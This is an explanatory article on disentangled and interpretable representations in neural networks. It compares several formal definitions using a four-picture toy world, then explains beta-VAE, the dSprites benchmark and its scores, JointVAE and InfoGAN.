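# Disentangled representations and class-specific filters in neural networks

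## What "disentangled" and "interpretable" mean

A representation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input, such as a photograph, at one of its layers. A representation is disentangled when its separate parts stand for separate factors of variation, which are the properties in which the data differ, such as who is in the photograph, where they stand and how the light falls. It is interpretable when a person can say what the parts stand for and predict how they will behave. These are different properties, though people who build such networks usually want both and often use the words together. Disentanglement itself has at least five conflicting definitions.

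*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea of disentanglement, which is older than the term, back at least to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1992. Much of the later research deals with generative models, networks that produce data from a small set of internal numbers and often learn without labels. Other researchers use the word "disentangled" for image classifiers in which each pattern detector responds to one or a few classes of object. Whether the two uses are equivalent depends on the definition chosen.

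### A world of four pictures

Suppose a world contains only four pictures, all equally common. Each shows a cat or a dog at the left or right of an otherwise empty frame. This world has two factors of variation, animal and position, with two values each.

A unit is one coordinate of a representation. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, many units come from filters. A filter is a small learned pattern detector that the network slides across the picture. Its output is high wherever the pattern matches, and the grid of these outputs is the filter's activation map. A filter for pointed ears would produce high values at the left or right of its map whenever the picture shows the cat, so the map indicates both whether there is a cat and which side it is on. If the network then keeps only the highest value in the map, that value still indicates whether there is a cat, but no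 longer where it is.

Now let a network boil each picture down to two units. Write the animal as 0 for cat and 1 for dog, and the position as 0 for left and 1 for right. Here are three ways to do it:

| Picture | Separate code | Mixed code | Parity code |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, left | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| cat, right | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| dog, left | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| dog, right | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |

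The separate code gives each factor its own unit. The mixed code stores the sum and difference of the two factors. In the parity code, the first unit gives the animal, and the second is 1 when exactly one of the two factors is 1. All three codes keep all the information about the factors, since each gives every picture a different pair of numbers.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Several of the definitions rest on three quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone looks at it:

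$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

The animal in the small world has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin, and the whole picture has 2 bits.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. The first unit of the separate code carries 1 bit about the animal and nothing about the position. The sum unit of the mixed code determines the animal half of the time, when it is 0 or 2. When it is 1, both animals are equally likely. It therefore carries half a bit about the animal and, by the same reasoning, half a bit about the position. The parity unit carries zero bits about the animal and zero bits about the position, but together with the first unit it determines the position completely. Mutual information between one unit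 and one factor misses information that the unit provides only in combination with other units.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

One can read the KL divergence as the average number of extra bits needed to describe draws from $p$ with a code built for $q$. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it is not symmetric. An album with three cats for every dog has a divergence of about 0.19 bits from an evenly split one, while the divergence in the opposite direction is about 0.21 bits. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the product of their separate distributions. Total correlation extends mutual information to any number of variables. Natural logarithms give results in nats, and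 one bit is about 0.69 nats.

### The informal definition

Most later work starts from a description without a formula. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) wanted representations that separate the various explanatory sources of the data. In their example, light sources, shapes and materials interact in a scene. Shadows fall across objects and create outlines where no object ends, and a good representation would separate the objects from the shadows. The separate code fits this description on any reading, while the mixed code and the parity code presumably do not, but the description includes no test to confirm this.

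Disentangling differs from invariance. An invariant feature does not react to some kind of change because it discards information about that change. For example, the highest value in the ear map is invariant to position because it doesn't record where the ear is. Bengio and colleagues argued that, since it is hard to know in advance which information a later task will need, the most robust approach is to disentangle as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. A network that outputs only "cat" or "dog" may classify perfectly and still fall short of that goal, because its output doesn't include other information, such as where the animal was.

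*Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (Higgins, Racanière and Rezende, 2022) makes the same distinction between two kinds of unit, using terms from neuroscience. An "exemplar" unit has a preferred stimulus, and its response falls off with distance from it. An "axis" unit responds in proportion to one kind of change and does not respond to others. In the paper's example, robots vary in head, arms and legs. Exemplar units make it easy to tell one class of robot from another but lose the information needed to group the robots by their arms, while axis units support both tasks.

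### Independent units

Bengio and colleagues also observed that different factors tend to change independently of each other in the data. That suggests something one can test: ask that the units be statistically independent, so that their joint distribution equals the product of their separate ones,

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n) = \prod_i p(z_i).$$

The test is attractive because nobody has to label the factors or specify what they are. Statistical independence is also the assumption behind independent component analysis, an older family of methods for separating mixed signals.

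In the small world, the separate code passes. The mixed code fails because its two units share a full bit of information: a sum of 0 or 2 forces the difference to be 0. But the parity code also passes, because its units behave like two independent fair coins, even though the second unit flips whenever either factor changes. A code that outputs the same two numbers for every picture passes too.

The test can also fail a code that should pass. Suppose the album changes so that three-quarters of the cats sit at the left and three-quarters of the dogs at the right. The units of the separate code now share about 0.19 bits of information, so they are no longer independent, but each still represents the same property as before.

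Independence also cannot always identify continuous factors. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, note that when the data depend linearly on factors whose distribution is unchanged by rotation, such as independent Gaussians with equal variance, the factors can be recovered only up to an unknown rotation, because rotated mixtures of them are just as independent. The problem is worse when the data depend nonlinearly on the factors. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, note that independence then cannot identify the factors without further assumptions. Encouraging independence may still be useful during training, but independence is neither necessary nor sufficient as a definition of disentanglement.

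### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Two groups working in parallel arrived at almost the same list of requirements, this time stated in terms of known factors. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, call them modularity, compactness and explicitness. In a modular representation each unit carries information about at most one factor. In a compact one each factor occupies a single unit, or only a few. In an explicit one a simple rule, such as a weighted sum with a threshold, recovers the value of a factor from the units. Eastwood and Williams speak of disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, so in their vocabulary "disentanglement" names one part of what makes a representation disentangled. (The literature has never quite recovered from this.)

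The separate code is modular, compact and explicit. The mixed code is explicit, because half the sum of its two units gives the animal and half their difference gives the position, but it is neither modular nor compact. In the parity code, the position depends on both units together, and no weighted sum with a threshold can extract it.

Modularity has an exact form. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, consider the function $m$ that leads from the factors, by way of the picture, to the code, and call it modular when it splits into one function per factor:

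$$m(y_1, y_2) = \big(m_1(y_1),\, m_2(y_2)\big)$$

In the small world, the check is that the animal unit must not change when the same animal moves. The paper's example has two binary factors, so it fits the four pictures. A code of the form (a, c), (a, d), (b, c), (b, d) is modular, but one with the values (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8) is not, because both units take a new value for every picture. The parity unit fails this check regardless of its mutual information with the factors.

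Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, define disentanglement by only two of the three requirements, modularity and recoverability. They proved that if a code is modular and the factors are recoverable from it, then each factor is recoverable from its own part alone. Neither property is enough by itself, since a code that sends every picture to the same value is perfectly modular but useless, and a rotation keeps all the information but mixes the factors. They also considered a code in which each part holds a copy of everything. One can read the animal from the first part and the position from the second, which seems to satisfy compactness, but each part also contains the other factor.

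Whether a factor is "recoverable" depends, though, on which decoding functions are allowed. Zhang and Sugiyama allow any function, which makes the parity code explicit, while Ridgeway and Mozer require a simple one. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) measures recoverability in two ways. Informativeness is how well the best available predictor can recover a factor, and explicitness is how little capacity a predictor needs to do so. Raw pixels can score well on informativeness but badly on explicitness.

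The scores that go with these requirements have blind spots of their own. Eastwood and Williams train a predictor for each factor and record how important each unit $i$ is for predicting each factor $j$. They rescale the importances of one unit so that they sum to 1, which gives a row of shares $P_{ij}$, and compute

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\,\log_K P_{ij}$$

where $K$ is the number of factors. The score is 1 when a unit matters for one factor only and 0 when it matters equally for all. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's distribution over the units. Both units of the mixed code get 0. With the parity code something strange happens. A predictor of the position needs both units, so the clean animal unit counts as important for two factors and the parity unit for only one, and the cleaner unit gets the lower score. Ridgeway and Mozer compute modularity from mutual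 information instead, by comparing a unit's information about its best factor with its information about the rest. The parity unit has no best factor, and their formula divides by zero.

The scores also depend on the choice of predictor. On images of a teapot that varied in pose and colour, Eastwood and Williams scored the same code from principal component analysis, a classical linear method, at 0.29 for disentanglement with a linear predictor and at 0.50 with random forests. Eastwood and colleagues proved that when all three scores are 1 and there are as many units as factors, the code matches the true factors up to their order and a reversible rescaling of each. The proof assumes that the measure of importance is zero exactly when the predictor ignores a unit.

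### Transformations that leave the rest alone

Higgins and colleagues derive the factors from the changes that a world can undergo. Their example is a grid on which one object moves a step up, down, left or right, wraps around at the edges, and changes colour in steps around a circle of hues. These changes form a group in the mathematical sense, so one can chain them and undo them. The group splits into three subgroups, which separately change the object's horizontal position, vertical position and colour, and each leaves the other two properties unchanged.

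A representation is disentangled with respect to such a split under two conditions. Every change $g$ in the world must have a counterpart in the representation, so that it makes no difference whether one changes the world state $w$ first and computes the representation $f$ afterwards, or the other way round: $f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w)$. And the representation must divide into subspaces so that each subgroup changes only its own:

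$$(g_1, g_2)\cdot(v_1, v_2) = (g_1 \cdot v_1,\; g_2 \cdot v_2)$$

The small world has two basic changes, "swap the animal" and "move it to the other side". Together with "do both" and "do nothing", they form a group of four. In the separate code, the swap changes only the first unit and the move changes only the second, as the definition requires. Class fits this scheme less naturally than position does. In the grid world, the changes count as symmetries because the object remains the same object, but a cat that turns into a dog does not remain the same animal. The swap still qualifies because the formal definition requires only a group that acts on the states of the world.

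The results for the other codes differ from those under the previous definition. The mixed code passes because its subspaces are the two diagonals of the plane, and Higgins and colleagues do not require subspaces to line up with units. They write that their definition agrees with the demand for modularity, but this is true only of subspaces, not of single units. The difference matters to anyone who wants to read a network one unit at a time.

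Whether the parity code is disentangled depends on how one splits the group. It is not disentangled if one splits the group into "swap" and "move", because the swap flips both units. But the group of four also splits into "do both" and "move", and the code is disentangled under that split because doing both flips only the first unit and moving flips only the second. Higgins and colleagues knew that a group may split in ways that mix, say, colour with position. They called such splits unnatural, left the search for natural ones to future work, and suggested that an agent might find them by acting in the world. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) proved the stronger result that still images cannot determine how the changes act. For example, a world whose colours change in the order red,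 green, blue produces exactly the same photographs as one whose colours change in the order red, blue, green.

Some intuitive factors cannot be disentangled by any representation under the definition. For example, rotations about three axes in space give different results when applied in different orders, so the group does not split into one subgroup per axis.

### One factor, several units

The definitions differ most explicitly on compactness. Ridgeway and Mozer listed it but argued against requiring it. For example, if an object's orientation is stored as a single angle, 359 degrees and 1 degree lie at opposite ends of the scale, even though the orientations are nearly the same. Storing the angle's sine and cosine instead keeps them close together but takes two units. They added that a network forced to find the smallest possible code may get stuck during training.

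Eastwood and Williams kept the requirement but accepted the point about circles, and in their own experiment several units came to resemble the sine and cosine of the teapot's orientation. Higgins and colleagues let a subspace have any number of dimensions. Extra dimensions become necessary if each change must also act on the representation as a linear map. The linear code that Higgins and colleagues give for the grid world uses six real numbers for three factors, and Caselles-Dupré and colleagues proved that a world with two circular positions needs four. In *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2022), Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues tested the usual models based on variational autoencoders, a family of generative networks, and found that most did not learn such codes unaided.

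The four pictures don't require more than one unit for position, since the two positions can be coded as −1 and 1, and the move is then multiplication by −1. Three positions on a ring would need two units. The case against compactness looks stronger, because the requirement rules out codes that separate the factors well and respect their geometry. However, *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) still lists compactness among the properties on which there is common agreement, with one dimension per factor as the ideal.

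### Independent effects on the data

Matthes and colleagues put independence somewhere else again, in the way that factors act on the picture. In the strictest of their versions two factors are independent when no pixel responds to both. If $g$ is the function that turns factors into a picture, then for one-dimensional factors $s_1$ and $s_2$, pixel by pixel,

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial s_1} \odot \frac{\partial g}{\partial s_2} = 0$$

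where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists of derivatives entry by entry. How often the values of the factors occur together plays no part, so the album with most of its cats at the left, which upset statistical independence, makes no difference here.

The four pictures do poorly by this standard. The formula strictly requires factors that vary smoothly, but the idea carries over. Swapping the cat for a dog changes the pixels where the animal sits, and moving the animal changes those same pixels, so animal and position are not independent at all. The pictures also fail a milder version, which requires only that each picture be a sum of one part per factor. If they met it, adding the pixels of "cat, left" and "dog, right" would give the same image as adding those of "cat, right" and "dog, left", and it does not. The definition works better for separate objects, such as a cat and a food bowl that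 never overlap, with everything about the cat grouped into one multidimensional factor.

Even separate objects violate the strict version when they cast shadows on or partly hide each other. Matthes and colleagues therefore offer weaker conditions that tolerate some overlap. In one, the sets of affected pixels may intersect as long as neither contains the other. Whether animal and position meet that condition would depend on how the artist drew them. In a test on synthetic data, training with a penalty meant to enforce separation worked reliably when the overlap was small but got stuck in poor solutions more often as the overlap grew.

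### Disentangled is not the same as interpretable

All five definitions relate units to each other, to factors, or to changes in the data. Interpretability instead relates units to a person, and testing it requires people, whereas most disentanglement scores can be computed from a table of factor values. Eastwood and Williams offered their framework as a way to do without a human judge. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) treats separability and interpretability as different dimensions of a representation within a single scheme.

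Either property can occur without the other. Suppose the small world has a hundred positions, and one unit stores the position through a scrambled table in which place 1 becomes 57 and place 2 becomes 8. The unit depends only on position and keeps all the information about it, so it is modular, but an observer could not predict how its value will change when the cat takes one step. Conversely, a unit that is active only for "cat at the left" is easy to name and predict, but it changes with both factors.

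Compactness seems to be partly about human understanding. Ridgeway and Mozer granted that it makes a representation easier to interpret, though they did not require it. Interpretability researchers have since adopted the disentanglement scores. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) uses them to count how many known concepts a single feature captures and how many features a concept needs. A high score there means that the features match a list of concepts chosen beforehand, but it doesn't establish whether a person looking at the features would understand them.

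Entanglement takes a different form in a classifier trained only to name the object in a picture, whose labels cover a single factor, class. One filter may respond to cats, dogs and buses, while information about cats may be spread over dozens of filters. Researchers call this many-to-many relation filter-class entanglement, and some try to remove it by training class-specific filters, which each respond mainly to one class or a few.

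## Beta-VAE: a stronger penalty on the latent code

Most early attempts at disentangling needed some advance knowledge of the factors, often as labels, but beta-VAE does not. It changes one number in the training objective of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative network that Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013).

### How a variational autoencoder works

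An autoencoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from that list. The numbers are its latent variables, the units from which the network produces data. A VAE adds noise to them on purpose. For a picture $x$ it works in three steps:

1. An encoder network outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each latent variable. These describe one bell curve per latent variable, and together the curves form a distribution over codes, $q(z \mid x)$.
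2. The VAE draws a value from each curve, $z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is standard Gaussian noise. Because the randomness enters from outside, training can still adjust $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ by following gradients.
3. A decoder network turns the code $z$ into a probability for every pixel, and so assigns a probability $p(x \mid z)$ to the original picture.

To make a new picture, one skips the encoder and draws a code from the prior $p(z)$, a fixed distribution in which every latent variable is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

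Ideally, training would raise $p(x)$, the probability that the decoder produces the real picture when its codes come from the prior. Computing this means averaging over all possible codes, which is infeasible. A VAE instead raises a quantity that can never exceed $\log p(x)$, the evidence lower bound:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

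The gap between the two sides is the divergence of $q(z \mid x)$ from the true distribution of codes given the picture. On the right, the first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second charges the encoder for every departure from the prior, and for bell curves it has a simple form, in nats:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \big(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\big)$$

A latent variable with mean 0 and variance 1 for every picture incurs no penalty and carries no information. To carry information, its mean must differ between pictures or its variance must shrink, and either change increases the penalty.

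### What beta does

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, set the problem up as a constrained one: reconstruct as well as possible while keeping the divergence below some limit. The standard method for such problems turns the limit into a price, $\beta$, and the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

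With $\beta = 1$, the beta-VAE is a plain VAE. The researchers hypothesised that a stronger penalty ($\beta > 1$) would push the network towards an efficient code, which would represent independent factors in separate latent variables.

Averaged over the data, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

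Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, used this identity to explain why beta-VAE has a drawback built in. Raising $\beta$ pushes $q(z)$ towards the prior, whose parts are independent, and that presumably helps. It also penalises $I(x;z)$, the information that the code holds about the picture, so reconstructions become blurry and factors that alter few pixels may disappear from the code. (Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the second part again to isolate the total correlation.)

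Higgins and colleagues found that disentanglement was best at intermediate values of $\beta$, and that the codes were entangled when $\beta$ was too low or too high. The best value varied widely with the data and the network. They used 4 for simple shapes, 5 for chairs, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. These values are hard to compare directly because the effect of $\beta$ depends on the number of pixels and latent variables.

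### dSprites and latent traversals

Measuring disentanglement requires data whose factors are known. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) provides such a dataset as a "unit test". Each 64-by-64-pixel picture shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. The shapes vary across 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical ones. Every combination occurs once, which makes 737,280 pictures. Shape accounts for only about 1.6 of the 19.5 bits needed to identify a picture.

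Researchers usually inspect a trained model with a latent traversal. They encode an image, vary one latent variable from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and look at the images the decoder produces. If a shape moves sideways and nothing else changes, that variable represents horizontal position. If the shape also grows, position and size are entangled in that variable.

With $\beta = 4$ and ten latent variables, beta-VAE used five on dSprites: one for each coordinate of position, one for scale and two for rotation, which resembled a sine and a cosine. No variable was devoted to shape. The rotation variables went through one cycle per full turn for the heart, two for the ellipse and four for the square. Their values therefore depend on shape as well as angle, so strictly speaking they are not modular. In the plain VAE, nearly every latent variable mixed at least two factors.

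Traversals on chairs and on photographs of faces also looked convincing. One produced an armchair with a round office-chair base, a combination absent from the data. But people have to judge traversals by eye, and Kim and Mnih pointed out that a fair comparison of methods would require inspecting many of them, across images and training runs.

### The 2017 score

Higgins and colleagues therefore also proposed a score. One picks a factor, such as scale, and generates many pairs of images. The two images in each pair have the same scale and random values for every other factor. The encoder computes the mean code of each image, and the absolute differences between the two codes are averaged over all pairs, unit by unit. A linear classifier then predicts from these averages which factor the pairs shared, and its accuracy is the score. The task is easy with a disentangled code, because the unit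 for the shared factor has an average difference near zero.

The four pictures of cats and dogs show what the score rewards. For the separate code, the average differences are (0, ½) when the pairs share the animal and (½, 0) when they share the position, so the classifier is always right. For the mixed code, they are (½, ½) in both cases, so the classifier can only guess. For the parity code, they are (0, ½) and (½, ½), which a linear classifier can also tell apart perfectly, so this code gets a perfect score too.

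The table gives the results on dSprites. The last two columns come from a separate test in which a linear classifier predicted the value of a factor directly from the code.

| Representation | Disentanglement score | Shape read correctly | Horizontal position read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| True factors | 100% | – | – |
| DC-IGN (partly supervised) | 99.3% | 44.8% | 47.6% |
| Beta-VAE, β = 4 | 99.2% | 50.1% | 52.3% |
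| PCA | 84.9% | 43.4% | 60.7% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% | 44.5% | 27.5% |
| Plain VAE | 61.6% | 41.6% | 16.5% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% | – | – |
| Untrained VAE | 44.1% | 39.4% | 16.7% |
| ICA | 42.0% | 59.6% | 26.0% |
| Guessing | 25% | 33.3% | 3.1% |

Beta-VAE matched DC-IGN, a network that trains with partial knowledge of the factors, and beat every other unsupervised method by a wide margin. This was the state of the art in 2017. Principal component analysis (PCA) came second among the unsupervised methods, which is surprising because it is purely linear. This is probably partly because two of the four scored factors are position coordinates, which PCA represents well.

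The score covers only four factors because the researchers left out shape. They also trained ten copies of each model, evaluated each copy three times and dropped the lower half of the thirty results to exclude failed runs. The 99.2% therefore describes the better runs, and with this family of methods, changing the random seed can affect the results considerably. The comparison with InfoGAN, another generative network, is also imperfect because the version tested had only continuous codes, although InfoGAN can use categorical ones.

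The score soon fell out of favour. Kim and Mnih showed that a beta-VAE could score 100% by capturing both coordinates and scale while ignoring rotation. The classifier recognises three factors by their own units and assigns the remaining cases to the fourth, much as it does with the parity code. Chen and colleagues objected that the score cannot detect whether each unit encodes a single factor. In the small world, for instance, a code would get full marks if one unit stored twice the animal plus the position and the other stored the animal minus twice the position, although both units mix both factors.

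Kim and Mnih's replacement metric is based on the single unit that varies least when a factor is held constant. By this stricter measure, in 2018, beta-VAE at its best setting averaged about 0.73 on dSprites, compared with about 0.82 for their own method, FactorVAE.

The 2017 score has also been inconsistent across studies. Shi (2026), in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, applied it to all five factors of dSprites and measured 0.51 for beta-VAE with $\beta = 4$ and 0.57 for the plain VAE. The networks differed from those of 2017, and the two figures come from different random seeds, so the inclusion of shape can't fully explain the gap from the 2017 results. Still, a gap that large suggests the score is a poor fixed standard for comparison.

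### Why a narrow channel might separate factors

The beta-VAE objective has no term for separate factors. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) explains why a larger penalty on divergence would produce them, using the information bottleneck, the principle of keeping only the information that a task requires. In beta-VAE the task is reconstruction. Each latent variable is a noisy channel, and the average divergence is an upper limit on the information that gets through.

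When the limit is tight, the bell curves of different pictures must overlap, and the decoder will sometimes confuse one picture with another. These mistakes add least to the reconstruction error when the confused pictures look alike, so training places similar pictures close together in the code. In an experiment with a blurry dot that varied only in its two coordinates, a plain VAE spread the coordinates over four latent variables, and the encoding jumped suddenly in places. A beta-VAE with $\beta = 150$ used two latent variables, and small steps in the code moved the dot by small amounts.

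Keeping similar inputs close together in the latent space would still allow the axes to rotate and mix the factors. Burgess and colleagues therefore added a second hypothesis, that factors differ in how much each nat of information about them improves the reconstruction. Because the encoder can only set its precision one latent variable at a time, this favours giving each factor its own variable.

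They tested part of this with a simplified model that received the true factors of dSprites through noisy channels, and raised its total capacity from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the model used all its capacity for position, since drawing a shape a few pixels off makes almost every pixel at its edge wrong. It began encoding scale at about 6 nats. The reconstructions showed the right shape at 15.4 nats and the right rotation at 23.8. The experiment supports the claim about order, but because the model received the factors already separated, it can't show that a network would separate them when given only pixels.

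The same idea led to a new training objective, in which a target capacity $C$ rises slowly from zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \gamma\,\big|D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - C\big|$$

A large $\gamma$ (1,000 in the runs by Burgess and colleagues) keeps the divergence close to the target. The network can learn position first and add other factors as the capacity of the latent code grows, and by the end there is enough capacity for sharp images. On a coloured version of dSprites, they reported reconstructions hard to distinguish by eye from the originals, and traversals that changed position, scale, shape, rotation and colour separately. They published no disentanglement scores for this model, which *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) later named AnnealedVAE.

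### The trouble with shape

Shape is the factor in dSprites that most resembles an object class, and beta-VAE captured it poorly. A linear classifier identified the shape from the code 50.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. ICA did better at 59.6%, but memory limits meant fitting it on two shapes at a time, so the figures may not be comparable. Kim and Mnih found that neither beta-VAE nor FactorVAE captured shape reliably, and Chen and colleagues treated it as noise in their evaluation.

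There are two possible reasons why shape is hard to encode. First, swapping an ellipse for a square changes few pixels, so a network with limited capacity gains little by encoding the difference. Second, shape has three discrete values, while a Gaussian latent variable is continuous and its prior puts most of the probability near zero. For example, suppose one latent variable has to distinguish cats from dogs, which are equally common, using means of −0.95 and 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.32. The two are then confused about once in 700 draws, and the KL penalty is about 1.1 nats, although the choice between cat and dog carries only 0.69 nats of information. A binary latent variable could encode that choice without error for a penalty of 0.69 nats.

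Handwritten digits help to separate the two explanations. In the MNIST dataset, the class of the digit changes many pixels, so the first explanation hardly applies. Yet Dupont (2018), in *Learning Disentangled Joint Continuous and Discrete Representations*, could not get beta-VAE to separate digit class from stroke and slant over a wide range of settings, and his traversals of the rising-capacity version showed the same failure. The discreteness of a factor therefore seems to be enough on its own to keep beta-VAE from separating it.

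Shi found a pattern that fits this. In several VAE variants trained on dSprites, one latent variable combined shape and scale, the two factors with the fewest values. Its distribution had many small peaks, one group for each of the 18 combinations of shape and scale. Ordinary beta-VAE showed the same pattern more faintly. Shi reported only the best of ten seeds, so it isn't clear how common this merging is.

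Dupont's remedy, JointVAE, adds a categorical latent variable to the Gaussian ones. With that change alone, the network put all the information into the continuous part, so he gave the two parts separate capacities that rise during training. On MNIST, the categorical variable alone then identified the digit in 88.7% of test pictures, without any labels in training. On dSprites, JointVAE separated the shapes better than competing methods, but its overall disentanglement score was 0.69, below beta-VAE's 0.73. *Learning Discrete and Continuous Factors of Data via Alternating Disentanglement* (2019) trained the discrete part differently and reached 99.66% accuracy on shape in its best run. More recently, *Unsupervised learning of acquisition variability in structural connectomes* (2026) applied such hybrid codes to maps of connections in the brain.

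A categorical variable needs a fixed number of categories, and Dupont chose ten for MNIST because he knew there are ten digits. With fewer, the model tended to merge digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9. With more, it split one digit by handwriting style, putting sevens with and without a middle stroke in separate categories.

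## InfoGAN: a categorical code that finds classes without labels

Two years before JointVAE, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) trained InfoGAN on the same handwritten digits, also without labels. One of its inputs came to select the digit, as JointVAE's ten-way variable later did. InfoGAN is a generative adversarial network rather than a variational autoencoder, and its objective rewards information in the code, whereas beta-VAE's penalises it.

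### Two networks in competition

That family is the generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014). A GAN trains two networks against each other. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a picture. A discriminator $D$ receives a picture, real or generated, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to raise the quantity below and updating the generator to lower it.

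$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

If the networks have unlimited capacity, the game has one optimum, where generated pictures have the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs ½ for every picture.

The game doesn't constrain how the generator uses its noise. In the world of four pictures, a generator that produces each picture a quarter of the time is perfect, even if every noise variable affects both the animal and its position.

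### The reward and its lower bound

InfoGAN splits the generator's input into ordinary noise $z$ and a code $c$, which consists of a few independent variables whose distributions the designer fixes in advance. A plain GAN could ignore the code and draw the same range of pictures for each of its values. Chen and colleagues therefore reward the mutual information between the code and the picture, with a weight $\lambda$:

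$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) - \lambda\, I(c;\,G(z,c))$$

The reward is high when one can work out from a generated picture which code went into it. Computing it exactly would require $P(c \mid x)$, the true distribution of codes given a picture, which is intractable. An auxiliary network $Q(c \mid x)$ estimates it instead. Writing $x$ for the generated picture, the definition of mutual information gives

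$$I(c;x) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c \sim P(c \mid x)}[\log P(c \mid x)]$$

Putting $Q$ in place of $P$ inside the logarithm changes the inner average by a KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim P(c \mid x)}[\log P(c \mid x)] = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P(c \mid x)}[\log Q(c \mid x)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

A divergence is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound. The average still runs over codes drawn from the unknown $P(c \mid x)$, but there is a way round this. Taking a generated picture and then drawing a code that could have produced it yields the same pairs, in the same proportions, as drawing a code and then generating a picture from it. The second order is easy to carry out, and the bound becomes

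$$L_I(G,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P(c),\; x \sim G(z,c)}[\log Q(c \mid x)] + H(c) \;\le\; I(c;x)$$

Training samples a code, generates an image with $G$, predicts the code from the image with $Q$, and adjusts both networks to improve the prediction. For a code with ten equally likely values, $H(c)$ is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats. The bound is then 0 if $Q$ gives every value a probability of one tenth, and about 2.30 if it always gives the correct value a probability of 1. $Q$ adds little computation because it shares most of its layers with the discriminator.

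### Ten categories of handwritten digits

For MNIST, the generator received 74 numbers: ten for a categorical code with ten equally likely values, two for continuous codes between −1 and 1, and 62 for noise. After training, changing the categorical code usually changed the digit. One continuous code tilted the digit from left to right, and the other changed its width. Details such as stroke thickness changed too, so the digits still looked natural. The continuous codes still had sensible effects at −2 and 2, outside the range used in training.

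The auxiliary network can also sort real digits into the ten categories. When Chen and colleagues matched each category to a digit type, 5% of the digits were misclassified, compared with 90% for random guessing. Only this matching required labels. They reported a single error rate, without its variation across training runs.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN with the same kind of auxiliary network, but did not reward its generator for making images that carried information about the code. In InfoGAN, the lower bound on this information quickly reached its maximum of 2.30 nats. The ordinary GAN's images carried little information about the ten-valued code, and changing the code had no clear meaning. The researchers acknowledged that an ordinary GAN with a different architecture might use the code more, but they had not seen this happen.

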